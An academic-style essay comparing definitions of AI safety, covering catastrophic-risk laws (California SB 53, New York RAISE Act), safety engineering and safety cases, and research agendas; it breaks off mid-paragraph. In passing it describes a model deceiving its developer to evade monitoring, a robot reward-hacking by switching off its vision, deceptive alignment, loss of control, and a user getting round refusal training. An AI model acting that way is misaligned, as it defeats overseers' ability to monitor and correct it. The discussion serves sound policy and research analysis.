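People who define AI safety by catastrophe mean different things by "catastrophe". The narrowest definition covers only human extinction. *ARCHES* adopts this limit because extinction is relatively concrete and most people agree that it matters. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that computer scientists distrust vague terms, and that it is easier to say whether humans still exist than whether some other future is equally bad.

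A wider version adds permanent losses that humanity survives, such as a dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power forever, or a world in which machines make all the important decisions and people can never take back control. Critch's own post uses a definition of this kind. In the interview, he preferred to call such outcomes "societal-scale" risks because he thought people trying to prevent permanent totalitarianism should not have to agree first on whether it would be worse than extinction.

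The widest version covers any disaster above a certain size, including one that a person causes deliberately. Suppose a terrorist uses a chatbot's advice to make a chemical weapon and kills 300 people. The attack doesn't threaten humanity's survival, and the chatbot has done what its user asked. Research on preventing such an attack would clearly count as AI safety on the widest version, but on the extinction-only version it would count only if the researchers hoped to apply it to something much larger.

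### Catastrophe as a legal threshold

Lawmakers who adopt the widest version have to specify how large a disaster must be to count. California's legislature first tried to do this in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes its successor, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), as the first law in the United States on the safety of frontier AI (the most advanced models). SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026.

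The law applies to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's handling of such a model would "materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". A risk of property damage also qualifies if the loss would be "more than one billion dollars". In either case, the harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

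- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form and from lawful activity by the federal government. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model contributed materially to the harm.

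New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), matches California's almost word for word, including the thresholds of "more than fifty people" and a billion dollars. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor then agreed on a version that used much of the California text.

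Suppose a developer's tests show that its model could give expert help to someone planning to release nerve gas in a small theatre. The information is not publicly available, and the danger is foreseeable and material. Both laws set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, so the risk is catastrophic if the attack could kill or seriously injure 51 people, but not if the theatre holds 50 and nobody outside would be hurt. No developer can predict casualties that precisely, so in practice the threshold can only separate scenarios by rough size.

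A high death toll is not enough by itself to meet the definition. Suppose a hospital relies on a frontier model to calculate drug doses, and one faulty update kills 60 patients. The death toll exceeds the threshold, but a wrong dose is not a weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from control. A doctor who made the same mistake would probably not be committing murder or assault. The risk of such an accident therefore seems to fall outside the definition, although 60 deaths would be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense.

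The lending model is much further from the threshold. It probably used far too little computing power to count as a frontier model. A refused loan is neither an injury nor damage to property, and the harm builds up over thousands of decisions instead of arising from one incident.

Some duties cover incidents below the threshold. Under SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, developers must report "critical safety incidents" to a state office within 15 days. These include any loss of control of a frontier model that injures even one person. They also include cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report the same kinds of incident.

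Under these laws, the word "catastrophe" can cover harms of very different sizes. The smallest human toll that qualifies in California or New York is 51 serious injuries. Extinction would kill more than 150 million times that number of people. A researcher who studies only extinction and an official who enforces SB 53 could both say they work on catastrophic AI risk, even though they work on few of the same problems.

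### Present and future systems

Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe the catastrophic-harm definition as concerned with future systems. That was a natural boundary for the field in 2020, when *ARCHES* stated that the AI systems of the time were too limited in ability and scope to pose existential risks. Anyone working on such risks had to think about systems that nobody had built.

The criterion has since become much weaker. Since the start of 2026, California's duties have applied to models that companies already release and use. In its findings, as copied in AGORA, the legislature cites recent advances in AI capabilities as a source of potential catastrophic risk and names AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Large developers must also assess the danger from models they use internally and, by default, send the state a summary every three months. These provisions now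 make managing catastrophic risk a routine duty for companies with products on the market, though they record what legislators feared and so are weaker evidence than a test of a particular model.

A criterion based on time also gives strange results. Suppose a team spends May testing whether an unreleased model could help someone make a pathogen, and the company releases the model in June. If AI safety covers only future systems, the test counts as AI safety in May, but the same test would not count in July, although the danger is the same.

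Holders of the view can drop the word "future" and refer instead to what a system can do. *ARCHES* points in this direction, arguing that AI could threaten human existence without reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning. California uses computing power as a rough proxy for ability, but the proxy may stop working because developers may learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation. Anticipating this, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and told a state department to review the definition of a frontier model every year.

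### The work it leaves out

Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that, even without the reference to the future, the definition seems to exclude much of the research that people call AI safety. The clearest example is engineering work that keeps self-driving cars from hitting pedestrians. Alondra Nelson told Albergotti that the term had always been broad. In her account, academic researchers and the trust and safety teams at technology companies first worked out what safe algorithms require, and the British government later tried to narrow the subject to technical problems of advanced AI.

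Holders of the view can reply, as they can about experiments on today's models, that research on self-driving cars counts if it could also help prevent a catastrophe. *ARCHES* lists 29 research directions on this basis and says that people will pursue many of them for unrelated reasons. It treats the overlap with present-day safety and ethics as an advantage, because researchers with different concerns can then work together.

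The reply brings back much of the missing work, but also some that the definition was supposed to exclude. According to *ARCHES*, present-day problems of fairness and accountability could become matters of existential safety if AI gains much more influence over the world. On that reasoning, the lending audit might qualify too. Holders of the view could require researchers to intend to prevent catastrophe, but this would exclude the engineer who only wants cars to stop for pedestrians, along with most audits.

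Critch would let "AI safety" cover everything from cars to extinction and use "existential safety" for the narrower field. Nobody would then have to deny that the engineer works on safety, and people who care about extinction could still have their own conferences, grants and research agendas. They would keep nearly everything the case for separation was meant to secure, but lose exclusive use of a familiar label that governments have put on institutes and summits.

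### Companies and present harm

The other main objection is political. If safety means preventing catastrophe, a company can call its products safe while they harm people every day. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic harm, with the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which treats discrimination as a safety problem. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. Wang thinks that terms like "catastrophic risk" mainly serve particular commercial and political interests and shut down wider debate. He cites Kamala Harris's question about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs: "is that not existential for her?"

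In 2023 hundreds of people, including technology executives, signed a public statement warning of extinction from AI. A law professor who specialises in AI responded in Undark that the public should worry when the people who build AI warn about it, but not for the reasons the signatories gave. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, published in Tech Policy Press, is more moderate. It accepts existential risk as a legitimate research topic and objects only to treating extinction from superintelligence as the sole or most urgent basis for AI policy.

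People who favour a separate field for catastrophe can reply that other laws still apply to present harms. Under the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, the act's duties add to those in other laws and take away no existing rights. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* also notes that most state AI laws and proposals deal with matters such as bias and discrimination. An applicant whom the bank's model treated unfairly would have to rely on those laws, so the strength of the reply depends on how well they protect her.

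They can also deny that concern about extinction requires indifference to smaller harms. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that many people might agree that unfair lending, for example, is less bad than extinction. But anyone who gets angry at colleagues for discussing it, he said, slows down the effort to make computer scientists face the harm their work can do. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for similar openness on political grounds, saying that AI safety advocates could gain public support by giving up some control of their message to people with more immediate worries. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, says in the piece that such people may also believe in "Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films.

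These replies leave open the danger that a company will exploit the label. New York's law has "AI Safety" in its title, but its definition of catastrophic risk does not cover biased lending decisions. A company could comply with the law and advertise that it meets the state's AI safety rules, and many customers would take this to mean more than it does. Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that rule would not obviously cover an advertisement that was literally true. A more exact name would help, because if the company could claim only to have managed its catastrophic risks, rejected loan applicants would have less reason to think that anyone had checked how it treats them.

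## The view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering

The engineering definition treats AI safety as safety engineering applied to AI systems. Engineers who work on aircraft or nuclear plants ask how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and whether people should have to accept the risk. They treat a danger as a safety problem even if it threatens fewer than 51 lives.

*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) defines AI safety as "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Strictly, this defines a condition that a hospital or an airline might achieve. To define a field, we have to add that AI safety research tries to bring about this condition, and that safety engineering is the way to do it.

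### Habli's definition, phrase by phrase

The definition includes the word "use" because safety depends on the setting. For a medical model, Habli's account of the setting includes the scanner that feeds it, the doctors who read its output, and the pressures on them, such as a staff shortage that leads a hospital to rely too heavily on technology. The same model could be safe in one hospital and unsafe in another. Read literally, "use" also excludes harms that occur while AI is being developed, before anyone has used the system. The all-harms definition covers these.

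"Caused by" covers indirect causes. A driverless car can hit someone directly, while a diagnostic model does harm through a doctor who trusts it.

Habli's definition doesn't specify which harms count. Habli wants AI safety to consider discrimination, misinformation and threats to democracy as well as the traditional harms to health, property and the environment. Habli also wants to keep the specialist methods that engineers have developed for physical and psychological harm. The lending audit therefore counts as AI safety on Habli's view, though it wouldn't if only the traditional harms counted.

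His other terms come from established engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety in technical standards. The guide gives the usual definition of risk and two terms for its causes. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. According to Fearnley and Habli, IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, uses the same general idea of safety as Habli. Standards for particular industries, such as ISO 26262 for cars, inherit this idea. Companies often cite compliance with these standards as evidence that they have met their legal duties.

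The word "unacceptable" leaves open who decides. Habli says acceptability is a social matter that engineers cannot settle by calculation. He wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, such as regulators, to take part in the decision. They need to know what benefits the system offers and whether the people who bear the risks also get the benefits.

Finally, "freedom" from unacceptable risk is rarely certain. Engineers can only give reasons for being more or less confident that a system is safe enough.

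### How the method works in a hospital

Suppose an emergency department wants to use a machine-learning model to rank arriving patients by urgency. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The safety team begins by describing the system and its setting. The model will rank adults only, and a nurse will see each ranking and can overrule it. The team then looks for hazards. The worst is that the model ranks someone having a heart attack as able to wait. It might also crash on a busy night, or mark so many healthy people as urgent that the ranking becomes useless.

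Next, the team estimates the risk from each hazard. The department sees 50,000 patients a year, of whom 1,000 need immediate treatment. In tests, the model ranks 2% of such patients too low, which would be 20 patients a year. Nurses notice 15 of these mistakes. Of the five patients who are left waiting, one dies or suffers lasting harm because of the delay. The risk is therefore one death or lasting injury a year.

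The risk is unacceptable because the hospital, its doctors, patients' representatives and the regulator have agreed to tolerate at most one such case every five years. Habli warns that clinicians' past performance may be a poor benchmark for new situations, which is a reason for caution about judging the model against the record of nurses working alone.

The team now tries to remove the hazard, and where it can't, to make harm less likely or less severe. It sends everyone with chest pain straight to a doctor, so the model never ranks them. If these patients accounted for half the expected harm, the risk falls to one case every two years. A nurse also re-examines everyone who has waited 15 minutes. If this prevents four-fifths of the remaining harm, the risk falls to one case every ten years. But doctors who see every patient with chest pain have less time for other patients. This is a new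 hazard, so the team has to return to its list.

Meeting the agreed limit may not be enough. Feakins and colleagues describe a principle behind British safety regulation, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". This means the hospital should keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Suppose having a second nurse check every ranking would cost £400,000 a year and prevent one more case per century. At £40 million per case, the hospital might reasonably decline. Whoever is responsible for the remaining risk, known as the risk owner, must then decide whether to accept it.

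The team presents its reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The main claim here would be that the model is acceptably safe for ranking adults in this department with a nurse on duty. The team supports it with claims about each hazard, using evidence such as test results and records of how often nurses overruled the model. The team also has to explain why the evidence supports the claims. Tests on last year's patients, for example, may be weak evidence of how safe the model will be in a winter with a new virus and exhausted staff.

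Safety cases formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and have since spread to other industries, including healthcare. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely rubber-stamps a decision. To avoid this, they start the safety case early in development and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. If the supplier of a hospital's AI model updates it, or the hospital starts using it for children, the team has to argue again that it is safe.

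### Why define the field this way

Supporters of the engineering definition can point to decades of practice in industries where mistakes kill people, and that experience gives them grounds for criticising AI companies. Feakins and colleagues say that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that passing its tests is only part of the evidence. They find that safety cases for frontier AI rely too heavily on tests of the finished model that find no dangerous behaviour. An engineer would also ask what the developer did earlier, such as whether it removed material about weapons from the training data.

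A shared vocabulary is another advantage, but it doesn't settle what "safe" means. Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond, in *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, report on a 2023 workshop that brought AI researchers together with lawyers and with safety engineers from other fields. They point out that people could call an AI system safe if it harms nobody, if it does more good than harm, if it does less harm than whatever it replaces, or even if it only might do less harm in future. The triage model would fail the first test and might pass the other three. Engineers have no formula for choosing between these standards, but their method requires the people responsible to choose one and defend it.

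The engineering definition also avoids much of the argument about the future of AI. An engineer who expects superintelligence within five years and one who thinks it is a fantasy can both see that the triage model ranks 20 patients too low. The definition also sets no minimum size for a harm. Feakins and colleagues ask whether goal misspecification, in which developers give a system the wrong goal, is a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage. In Guide 51's terms, it is a hazard at any scale, and the scale affects the severity of the harm.

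### Including people and institutions

In the triage example, much of the protection comes from nurses and hospital procedures. Some safety engineers focus on people and procedures like these. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the ideas of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, to AI. In this sociotechnical approach, safety is a property of the whole system of machines, people and institutions, so nobody can establish it by examining the model alone.

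Dobbe discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The test driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been looking at her phone, and most press coverage focused on her. US investigators named her conduct as the probable cause, but they also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures to keep them alert. Someone who studied only the car's software would have missed both the driver's conduct and Uber's failures.

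A reliable component can also be part of an unsafe system. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives the example of accurate facial recognition used by people who want to persecute a minority. Conversely, a safe system can include an unreliable component. AI weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but pilots get live measurements and train for sudden weather changes.

Following Leveson, Dobbe doubts that probabilities are always the best way to understand risk. He prefers to identify dangerous states and set rules that keep the system out of them. Instead of aiming for one serious case every ten years, the hospital might require that no patient wait more than 15 minutes without a nurse's examination. Staff can check every night whether they are following this rule, but they might need decades to find out whether the ten-year estimate was right. The hospital still has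 to judge likelihood when it decides whether 15 minutes is short enough.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) uses similar ideas to organise tests of systems that produce text, images or sound. It proposes evaluating them at three levels: what the system can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society, the economy and the environment. To study misinformation, for example, researchers would test whether a model produces false statements, whether people believe them, and whether public trust in the media declines. Weidinger and colleagues surveyed existing evaluations in October 2023 and found that most were at the first level. They also argue that a threshold for "safe enough" is legitimate only if it comes from a suitable process, such as an expert group, a democratic institution or a fair public deliberation.

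The sociotechnical approach can include work on injustice. Dobbe treats the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, as a safety failure. The authorities had used a risk classification system whose algorithms discriminated by ethnicity and income. Many families went into debt, and some had to sell their homes. Dobbe argues that the designers should have considered what a false accusation would do to a family's finances and health. By the same reasoning, the lending audit could be part of a safety analysis, along with a study of how the bank's staff use the model and how applicants can appeal.

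### Concept creep

Traditional safety engineers would not have counted a false accusation of fraud as a safety failure. Fearnley and Habli explain the change as "concept creep", a term that the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. One of his examples is bullying, which in the 1970s meant deliberate, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. The concept later widened "horizontally" to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or harassing someone online, and "vertically" to milder behaviour, such as a single or unintended act.

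Fearnley and Habli argue that the idea of safety in AI has widened in both directions. They start from the traditional list of harms because, they say, it is clear, industrial standards use it, and safety science has influenced AI safety research. On that list, harm to health mainly means bodily injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma. It also includes mental overload, which can make a pilot with a cluttered cockpit display react too late.

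The horizontal change added systemic injustice and existential risk. Traditional safety engineers had treated injustice as secondary, if they considered it at all, but Britain's AI Safety Institute listed systemic discrimination and influence on democracy among the matters relevant to safety. For existential risk, Fearnley and Habli cite groups such as the European Network for AI Safety, which describes the field as protecting humanity from uncontrollable AI.

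It is odd to call extinction a new kind of harm, because if one death in a factory is a safety matter, eight billion deaths must be too. Extinction by AI would be new mostly because of its cause, a kind of machine that nobody has yet built. Fearnley and Habli have a better case for a new kind of harm when they point out that existential risk also includes the loss of human autonomy and of the ability to create a worthwhile future, since people could suffer these losses without physical injury.

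The vertical change added milder harms to mental and emotional wellbeing. Researchers have proposed safety tests that check a chatbot's effect on users' mental health or look for offensive language. The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems that cause physical or psychological harm, but it doesn't define psychological harm. Fearnley and Habli link this change to concern for vulnerable people, since a chatbot that adapts to each user might do little harm to most of them but seriously hurt someone who is already depressed.

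Fearnley and Habli expect a broader concept of safety to bring better safety cases, as well as a fuller view of how harms interact. Most safety cases have dealt with physical harm. Considering other harms too gives developers a reason to explain whom they protected and how they made trade-offs. The hospital, for example, might have to say whether its safety case covers longer waits for patients who speak little English.

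The drawbacks include the field's disputes over injustice and longtermism. Fearnley and Habli also repeat a warning from the literature on concept creep that stretching a concept to cover mild cases can trivialise severe ones.

They don't call the change progress or decline, but they warn against both extremes. Treating everything as a safety issue would make the concept useless in practice, while holding strictly to the traditional concept could miss much of the real damage that AI does. They ask researchers, practitioners and policymakers to state which concept of safety they are using. This is good advice for the hospital, which can list the relevant harms on the first page of its safety case. A funder still has to decide which harms belong on its list, and it can't settle that by looking at the history of the word.

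### Theory and governance

Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that the engineering definition excludes theory and experts who aren't engineers. This objection applies less clearly to the engineers discussed here, who want a broader field. Habli wants affected people to help decide which risks are acceptable, and Dobbe calls for work across disciplines.

Dobbe's version includes much of AI governance. He argues that accidents often have institutional causes, so a safety analysis has to cover audits, incident reporting and the division of responsibility between companies and regulators. Like research on brakes, research on a law that requires developers to report accidents would count as safety research because it aims to prevent accidents.

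The search for hazards can involve theory. Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case that includes deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' goals, among the hazardous events. Judging how likely this is requires asking whether current training methods encourage deception, which Feakins and colleagues consider relevant to a safety case. Engineers will need theorists' help to answer that question, just as aircraft designers rely on physicists who study how metal cracks.

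This reply works only if the definition is read loosely, so that AI safety includes any research that helps engineers identify or reduce risk. Most of the excluded theory then counts as AI safety, but the field becomes nearly as wide as under the all-harms definition. If the research has to use engineering methods, the objection stands. The loose reading fits these engineers' own work better, but it still requires some connection to the risks of using a system, which an abstract argument about all possible intelligent agents may not have.

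### Systems without fixed operating conditions

The hospital could estimate its risk because it knew who would use the model, on which patients and for what purpose. A general-purpose chatbot may help one person with homework and advise another about chest pain. Habli says developers of such systems often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose. Even when a hospital chooses a purpose itself, it may not have enough access to the model and its training data to estimate how often the model will fail.

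Dobbe responds by questioning whether people should use such systems at all where safety is critical. In his 2025 paper, he calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron. He cites Leveson's "curse of flexibility", the idea that physical materials limit what engineers can build, while software developers can keep adding functions until nobody understands what the program should or shouldn't do. For many safety-critical uses, he recommends simpler systems that engineers can analyse. On this advice, the hospital should buy a purpose-built triage model. That would protect its patients, but not someone at home who asks a chatbot whether to call an ambulance.

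Other engineers want to extend the method. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes building safety cases around the whole system. The University of York's *The BIG Argument* presents this approach as suitable for systems that use frontier and general-purpose models. The university's Centre for Assuring Autonomy adds that it covers whether an autonomous system can operate safely "within and beyond its defined context". These descriptions come from the institution that developed the approach. It would be stronger evidence if independent engineers had examined and accepted a safety case for a widely used chatbot.

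Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that many of their field's quantitative methods may not work for frontier AI. They also see a problem with treating extinction as infinitely severe, because even a tiny probability of it would then produce an infinite risk. They suggest that the principle of making risk "as low as reasonably practicable" eases the problem, because it allows a developer to stop when further precautions would cost too much for the improvement they bring. But if the harm is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to even a slight reduction in its probability. Assessors would have to give extinction a finite severity or set a maximum acceptable probability. Either way, they would need to estimate how likely the system is to cause extinction, and people who disagree about the future of AI will give very different estimates.

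The engineering definition requires no forecast about advanced AI when it is applied to the triage model, but estimating the risk from the most powerful systems does require one. Engineers can reply that the burden of proof is on the developer. A hospital that had no idea how often its model missed heart attacks would have no safety case, and neither would a company that cannot estimate the chance of catastrophe.

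Developers may need new research before they can meet that burden. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues describe sixteen arguments that developers might use to show that advanced AI is safe. They rate each for how soon developers could make it, how much confidence it could provide and how well it would apply to very powerful systems. None gets the top rating on all three. They think strong arguments for very powerful systems will probably require research advances. A definition that limits AI safety to applying established engineering methods would leave out much of that research.

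## A wide field with a named core

A core definition may suit someone who finds the all-harms definition too loose and the catastrophic-harm definition too strict. It covers a wide field but identifies some problems as central, so a funder can count the lending audit as AI safety and still spend most of its money on other problems. Some researchers define the core as a kind of failure, some emphasise certain risks, and others choose the problems that more capable AI will not solve by itself.

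### Accidents at the centre

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, write about accidents, which they define as "unintended and harmful behavior" that results when people design AI systems badly. They describe five research problems and illustrate each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean.
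- **Reward hacking.** The designers reward the robot when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object it finds.
- **Safe exploration.** While trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** The robot has learned to clean factory floors with harsh chemicals and uses them in an office.

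Side effects and reward hacking happen because the designers gave the robot the wrong objective. In the oversight problem, they know what they want but can't practically check for it often enough. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can cause harm even when the objective is right, because the robot has learned too little about its surroundings.

An accident can be any size. Amodei and colleagues' examples include a broken vase and an AI system that overloads a power grid because it wrongly concludes that a region needs more electricity. They thought researchers could study accidents productively without discussing superintelligence.

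Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as evidence that something like their all-harms definition is common in the field, but the paper fits a core definition better. It says that public discussions often use "AI safety" to mean reducing the risk of accidents. Under the heading "Related Problems in Safety", it also lists privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. The paper is about accidents, and it treats these other topics as neighbouring parts of a larger subject.

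Amodei and colleagues use "abuse" to mean using an AI system to attack people, as when a criminal trains a hacking program. If AI safety were only about accidents, it would leave out most work on deliberate misuse, including the case of the terrorist who gets a chatbot's help with a chemical weapon. How much it would leave out depends on whose intentions decide what counts as an accident, and Amodei and colleagues refer to the designer's. Suppose the chatbot's developer trained it to refuse questions about weapons, and the terrorist got round the training with a cleverly worded request. The chatbot's answer could then count as an accident, because it was harmful and the developer didn't intend it, even though the terrorist did. If the developer had never tried to prevent such answers, the same answer would be harder to call an accident.

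François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, avoid this difficulty by including both intended and unintended harms. They report on a meeting of more than 45 experts about the safety of openly available models. They compare a system built to do harm to a weapon, and a general-purpose system to a hammer, which people can misuse on purpose or through carelessness. They also note that a user's intentions are often hard to discern and may change. A funder would therefore have trouble applying a criterion based on intent.

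The accident criterion also leaves out harm from systems that work as planned. For example, a company might replace half its staff with software that makes no mistakes. The criterion also excludes the slow harms that Critch compares with pollution, since each system in his example does what its owner wants.

The lending audit is harder to classify. The bank presumably didn't ask for a model that discriminates, and the model may have learned to do so from poorly chosen data. That would make the discrimination an accident under Amodei and colleagues' definition. But they list fairness among the related problems, while noting that many of these overlap with accidents. Anyone who uses their criterion has to decide whether to follow the definition or the list.

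### Emphasis on rare and long-term risks

Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a wider field. It defines machine learning (ML) safety as ML research that tries to make the use of ML more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks come from the many different events that are each rare. For example, a self-driving car may meet a stop sign printed on a shirt, fixed to an open gate, or held upside down by a traffic officer, and a mistake in any of these cases could kill someone.

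They divide the field into four problems:

- **Robustness** means building models that withstand attacks and unusual situations.
- **Monitoring** means detecting malicious use, checking a model's predictions and finding abilities that nobody expected it to have.
- **Alignment** means building models that safely pursue human values, which are hard to specify.
- **Systemic safety** means using machine learning against wider dangers to the way people handle AI systems, such as cyberattacks.

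*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) finds that the 2016 agenda concentrates on robustness and alignment, while the later one adds monitoring and systemic effects. Monitoring extends the field to cover deliberate misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues want detectors that warn a system's operators when someone seems to be using it in a new way to develop weapons or attack computers.

They give this emphasis because ordinary commercial effort falls short on some problems. Companies have an incentive to make products fairly robust, but much less to prepare for events nobody has experienced. Competition can make this worse. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 737 MAX, which Boeing designed with unsafe shortcuts to keep pace with competitors. Two crashes within five months killed 346 people.

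This field has an odd outer boundary. It includes research that teaches a translation model another fifty languages, because that would make machine learning more beneficial. Such research need not prevent any harm, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini would exclude it. Yet the field leaves out law and philosophy, because it is limited to machine-learning research. Within machine learning, then, the definition relies almost entirely on the word "emphasis" to single out safety research.

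That word doesn't settle whether the lending audit is in the field. The audit is far from the centre, because unfair refusals are neither rare nor far in the future, but the definition doesn't exclude it. Two officials deciding how to spend £10 million could both understand and accept the definition yet disagree about funding audits. One might give £3 million to bias audits and the rest to work on rare disasters, while the other might give audits nothing.

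A defender can reply that the officials have to rank proposals anyway, so they don't need a sharp boundary. If two projects look equally good and only one concerns rare failures, the emphasis is a reason to choose that one. This is a fair defence of emphasis as a spending policy, but it doesn't help a conference reviewer decide whether a paper on bias is on topic, or a minister decide which experts to invite.

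### What two international documents include

In practice, people who use an emphasis often add a list. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, summarise the evidence on AI risks for governments, under a mandate from the Bletchley Park summit. They cover only general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. Within that scope they focus on "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They discuss eight, in three groups:

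- **Malicious use** covers crime that uses AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions** cover unreliable systems and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks**, which result from widespread use of AI, cover effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

Half of these risks involve malicious use, which the accident criterion mostly leaves out.

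The 2025 edition also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio, Clare and colleagues say they narrowed the scope after extensive consultation. They think careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and they want to complement other efforts, such as a new United Nations scientific panel. They don't claim that bias has stopped being a safety issue, but the lending model now falls outside their report because it does only one job and because bias is no longer among the topics.

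A reader could not work out this list from the phrase "emerging risks". The most advanced models can discriminate too. The report includes sexual images made without the subject's consent, although it describes their occurrence as well documented. It also discusses loneliness among users of AI companion apps, which is not obviously a graver or newer problem than discrimination. The report covers whatever is on the list, which its compilers can change from one year to the next.

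*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) centres instead on technical research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". It sets out research topics following an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It excludes policy research and, like the *International AI Safety Report*, deals mainly with general-purpose AI. It describes technical solutions as necessary but not sufficient for AI safety.

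Song and colleagues group the research by when people would use it. Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe a harm is, development produces systems that behave as intended, and control covers monitoring and intervention once a system exists. Risk assessment includes a wide range of topics, such as tests for dangerous abilities, the danger that AI escapes human control, and studies of AI's effects on jobs, inequality, market concentration, privacy, mental health and education. If a bank used a general-purpose chatbot to make lending decisions, a study of the effect on inequality would fit easily in this category.

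The next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), added societal resilience as a fourth main area because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Resilience means preparing society for failures and misuse. One priority is to screen commercial orders for synthetic DNA, so that people who have learned from a chatbot how to make a pathogen still can't buy the materials. Someone could do that research without examining an AI system.

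They also prioritise stopping AI-generated child abuse images. They describe that science as comparatively mature and say progress now depends on common standards, adoption and safeguards that users can't easily remove. Bengio, Clare and colleagues, by contrast, concentrate on the risks that scientists understand least. The two documents appeared within six months of each other, and Yoshua Bengio chaired one and sat on the steering committee of the other. The documents don't contradict each other, because one summarises evidence and the other sets a research agenda. But an official using them to identify the centre of AI safety would get two different answers, one based on uncertainty and the other on urgency.

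### Problems that better models do not solve

Song and colleagues' contrast between "trustworthy" and "powerful" suggests a more exact criterion. AI companies are already trying to make their models more capable, so safety researchers may not need to work on problems that will disappear as those companies succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues had a version of this idea in 2021, when they said they would focus on cases where greater capabilities could be expected to make systems less safe, or where problems seemed likely to get harder within the decade.

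*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which Hendrycks also worked on, turned the idea into a definition of AI safety for machine-learning research: a set of clear research goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". Safetywashing means presenting work as safety research when it doesn't improve safety any more than it improves other qualities. A company might train a larger model, find that it scores higher on a "safety" test, and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues also blame researchers who describe ordinary capability work as safety in grant applications, and a habit of counting whatever safety teams produce as safety research.

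They tested for separability in three steps. First, they collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks (standard tests) of general abilities such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

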